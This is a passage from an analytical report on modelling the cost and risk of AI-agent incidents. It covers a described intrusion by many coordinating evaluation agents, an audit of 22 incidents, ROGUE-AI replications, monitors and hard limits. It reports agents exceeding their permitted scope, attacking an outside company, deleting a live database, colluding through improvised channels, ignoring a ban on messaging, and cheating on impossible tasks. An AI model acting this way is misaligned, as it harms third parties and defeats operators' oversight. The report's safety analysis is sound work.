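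In the three-state model, the June alert adds nothing to the removal rate r, because the hazard remained. The rebuild removed the hazard, but it was far more likely to return than the average q implies, because the impossible tasks and the shared service were still there. It would therefore be a mistake to credit a stop on June 27 with preventing the whole intrusion. OpenAI interrupted its evaluations a week later, and the intrusion still happened.

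OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI has monitors that read agents' written reasoning but did not run them on the evaluations involved. It has since studied the agents' behavior closely and improved its monitoring, so the claim is weak evidence of how well monitors would detect an unfamiliar incident.

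### Why multiplying per-agent probabilities misleads

Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of completing each step. An agent working alone completes all five with probability 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If 1,200 agents each work alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in eight million.

If the agents share what they find, each step needs only one success among the 1,200. The chance of passing a step is then 1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or 99.9994%, and the chance of passing all five is about 99.997%, even though the individual agents are no more capable than before. This example overstates the chance of success because it assumes that every agent tries every step and can reuse any other agent's success. However, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that similar agents probably could not have reached alone.

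Multiplying a per-agent rate by the number of agents also fails to predict how many will take part in an incident. Suppose tests of isolated agents show that one in 10,000 would attack an outside company. With 20,000 independent agents, the expected number of attackers is two, and the probability of 700 or more is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁰. Raising the rate to 3.5% after the event would make the expected number 700, but the model would then predict between about 650 and 750 attackers in nearly every evaluation of that size. The 20,000 agents shared a model, a service and a channel, so for this purpose they are closer to one observation than to 20,000 independent ones.

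(The figure of 20,000 is an assumption, because OpenAI withheld the exact number. The transcripts also cover only agents that used the channel, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of all agents joined.)

Bouke gives the general formula. If each of N independent agents has probability F of causing an out-of-scope effect, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − F)ᴺ.

However the agents depend on one another, the chance lies between F and the smaller of N·F and 1. These bounds require F to describe agents under the conditions of the actual run, so a value measured on isolated agents cannot be used if the agents in that run can share discoveries.

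The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The broad sequence of events is well supported because OpenAI's account matches it, but the more detailed percentages are less certain.

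### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke compared the Hugging Face case with 21 others in an audit of publicly documented events from January 2025 to September 26, 2026. In each event, an agent using tools caused or attempted something outside its permitted scope. The audit includes only events with a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a government body.

In 13 of the 22 incidents, according to the sources, the agent continued rather than stopping or asking for help. Five sources do not mention stopping. The other four are mixed, including one in which the agent tried repeatedly to give up but a configuration error kept the run going. Seven incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through an improvised channel that nobody had intended to provide. Six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its scope,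 and in another nine it is unclear from the sources whether this was the case.

These findings matter for cost because stopping competes with harm. In Bouke's model, each attempt ends in completion, a safe stop or an out-of-scope effect, or else the run continues. For an impossible task, where completion cannot happen, the chance that an agent with unlimited attempts eventually causes an out-of-scope effect is

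e/(e + g),

where e is the chance of such an effect per attempt and g is the chance of a safe stop. If e is 0.001, an agent that gives up with probability 0.05 per attempt causes harm 2% of the time, while one that gives up with probability 0.001 does so half the time. Giving agents an easy way to stop may therefore be worth more than another check. Bouke cites an experiment with deliberately impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5 cheated on 54% of them, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person.

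The model ends at the first harmful event, which seriously limits its use for estimating losses. It cannot represent an agent that causes harm and then stops, as one did in the audit, or an attack that spreads after the first breach. In the Hugging Face incident, it would end just as most of the losses began. An operator could use it to estimate the chance of a first incident and add a trigger model to estimate what follows.

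The classifications are also uncertain. When a second reader coded the incidents without seeing the first reader's answers, the two readers agreed on stopping in 77% of cases and on whether the task was feasible in only 55%.

### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Replaying an incident on paper assumes that the reported cause is correct. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested reported causes by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline, along with a control version that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests wipe the live database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one.

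Wang and colleagues made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models three times in each version, with and without the hazard. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs without it. The researchers designed the controls so that nothing an agent did could cause the reported harm, which partly explains the low control rate and makes the rates with the hazard more informative.

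The results suggest that the type of hazard matters more than the choice among these five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in replications with a planted instruction but caused harm in 62% of runs with a malicious or altered tool. The models' overall harm rates differed by only 15 percentage points.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications, but the five current models reproduced it in only 57. Another 23 replications succeeded only with older or weaker models, and 16 only after the researchers gave the agent more turns or changed other details.

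A replication gives the chance of harm when the hazard is present, but to use it in an expected-cost model, the operator also needs to know how often the hazard occurs. If one run in 500 contains the hazard and the agent then causes harm 25% of the time, the chance of an incident is 0.0005 per run. At $5,000 per incident, checking every run is worth at most $2.50 per run.

Replications can also test checks, though the same caution applies. The five models caused no harm when a confirmation step was in place. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task required, which makes d equal to 1 by design. By contrast, Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

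ROGUE-AI also replicated the first step of the Hugging Face case. Seventy agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate environments, and half lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, the first after 62 seconds. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. So a shared obstacle and a visible channel were enough to start the communication. The replication did not reproduce the spread, because no agent that held a key opened the board.

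### What published incidents leave out

Published incidents can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Nobody knows how many agent runs had no incident, and the incidents that become public are not a random sample.

Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment, because Bouke required a primary source and developers mostly publish reports on their own tests. Of the 199 incidents that qualified for ROGUE-AI, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker. Researchers demonstrated another 89 on a product, and all but one of those involved an attacker. An operator who estimated the mix of risks from everything published would therefore spend too much on defenses against attackers.

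Large incidents are also more likely to be reported. Suppose that of every 1,000 incidents, 990 are minor and 10 are large clusters, and that 1% of the minor incidents and half of the large clusters become public. About a third of published incidents will then be large clusters, although large clusters make up only 1% of all incidents.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Incidents that qualified for ROGUE-AI rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in 2026 up to October, but the use of agents and interest in their failures may also have grown. Counts also miss recent incidents that have not yet been detected or disclosed. In one incident in Bouke's audit, an agent accessed an Australian government website on June 18, 2026, the developer detected it on August 11, and the public learned of it on September 24. Companies also choose what to disclose. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about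 discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected their judgment in drafting and redacting their report, though they stand by its conclusions.

An operator should take base rates from complete internal logs and use published incidents to find mechanisms missing from the model. Even internal logs contain only the incidents that a person or an automated system detected.

### Reporting the result

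A single expected loss hides most of what a decision-maker needs. For the running example, with five incidents recorded in 10,000 actions, a useful report might read as follows:

Without checks, the expected loss is $500 per run, with a 95% range of about $160 to $1,170 if incidents are independent. We recommend not checking every action, because each check costs $3 and would prevent an estimated $2.00 of losses, with a range of 65 cents to $4.70. Ten more incidents in the next 10,000 actions would bring us to the break-even point. We have not measured how incidents cluster. The average loss in the worst 1% of runs would be $7,410 if incidents are independent and $50,000 if they come in groups of ten. If we could not absorb a $50,000 loss, we should check every action until we know more.

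This gives the range, the assumption behind it, the worst runs and the evidence that would change the recommendation. A range from one model does not account for the possibility that the model has the wrong form, so the report should also give results from any other model that the replays did not rule out.

### Hard limits and expected cost

Some operators prefer a hard limit that applies regardless of the expected-cost calculation. After the intrusion, OpenAI adopted one for its most severe alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the evaluation had continued while its significance was still unclear.

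The argument for a hard limit is strongest when a loss is irreversible. Expected cost balances rare large losses against many small savings, which makes sense only if the operator survives to collect the savings. The calculation also requires a figure for L, and nobody can estimate the cost of an unprecedented intrusion to within a factor of ten. The estimate is even less reliable when λ might be 1 or more. A fixed rule is quicker to apply and harder to argue away under pressure to finish an evaluation.

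The main argument against a hard limit is that it puts an unstated price on preventing an incident. Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and one severe alert in 500 is real. Pausing for every severe alert then costs $10 million per real incident, which is worthwhile only if pausing for a real incident prevents more than $10 million in losses on average. If it prevents only $1 million, the operator would do better to spend the money on a more accurate monitor. Staff may also learn from frequent false alarms to dismiss alerts within the 30 minutes.

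A hard limit also does not address undetected hazards, and it works only if the agent cannot ignore it. In some ROGUE-AI runs, the instructions prohibited messages between agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. Removing the shared service would have imposed a limit they could not ignore.

Hard limits work best for actions that the operator can block outright and whose losses no one can undo or reliably value. Expected cost can still help choose the least expensive way to stay within the limit. For other actions, the baseline rule and its extensions make better use of a limited budget.

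The risk limit should apply to the whole group of agents. Bouke derives the largest number of attempts that keeps one agent's risk below a chosen level. With e and g both equal to 0.001 on an impossible task, a 1% limit allows ten attempts. But if 1,000 independent agents each have a 1% risk, at least one will almost certainly cause harm. To keep the group's risk at or below 1% however the agents' risks are linked, each agent's risk must be at most 0.001%, measured with the channels the agents can use.
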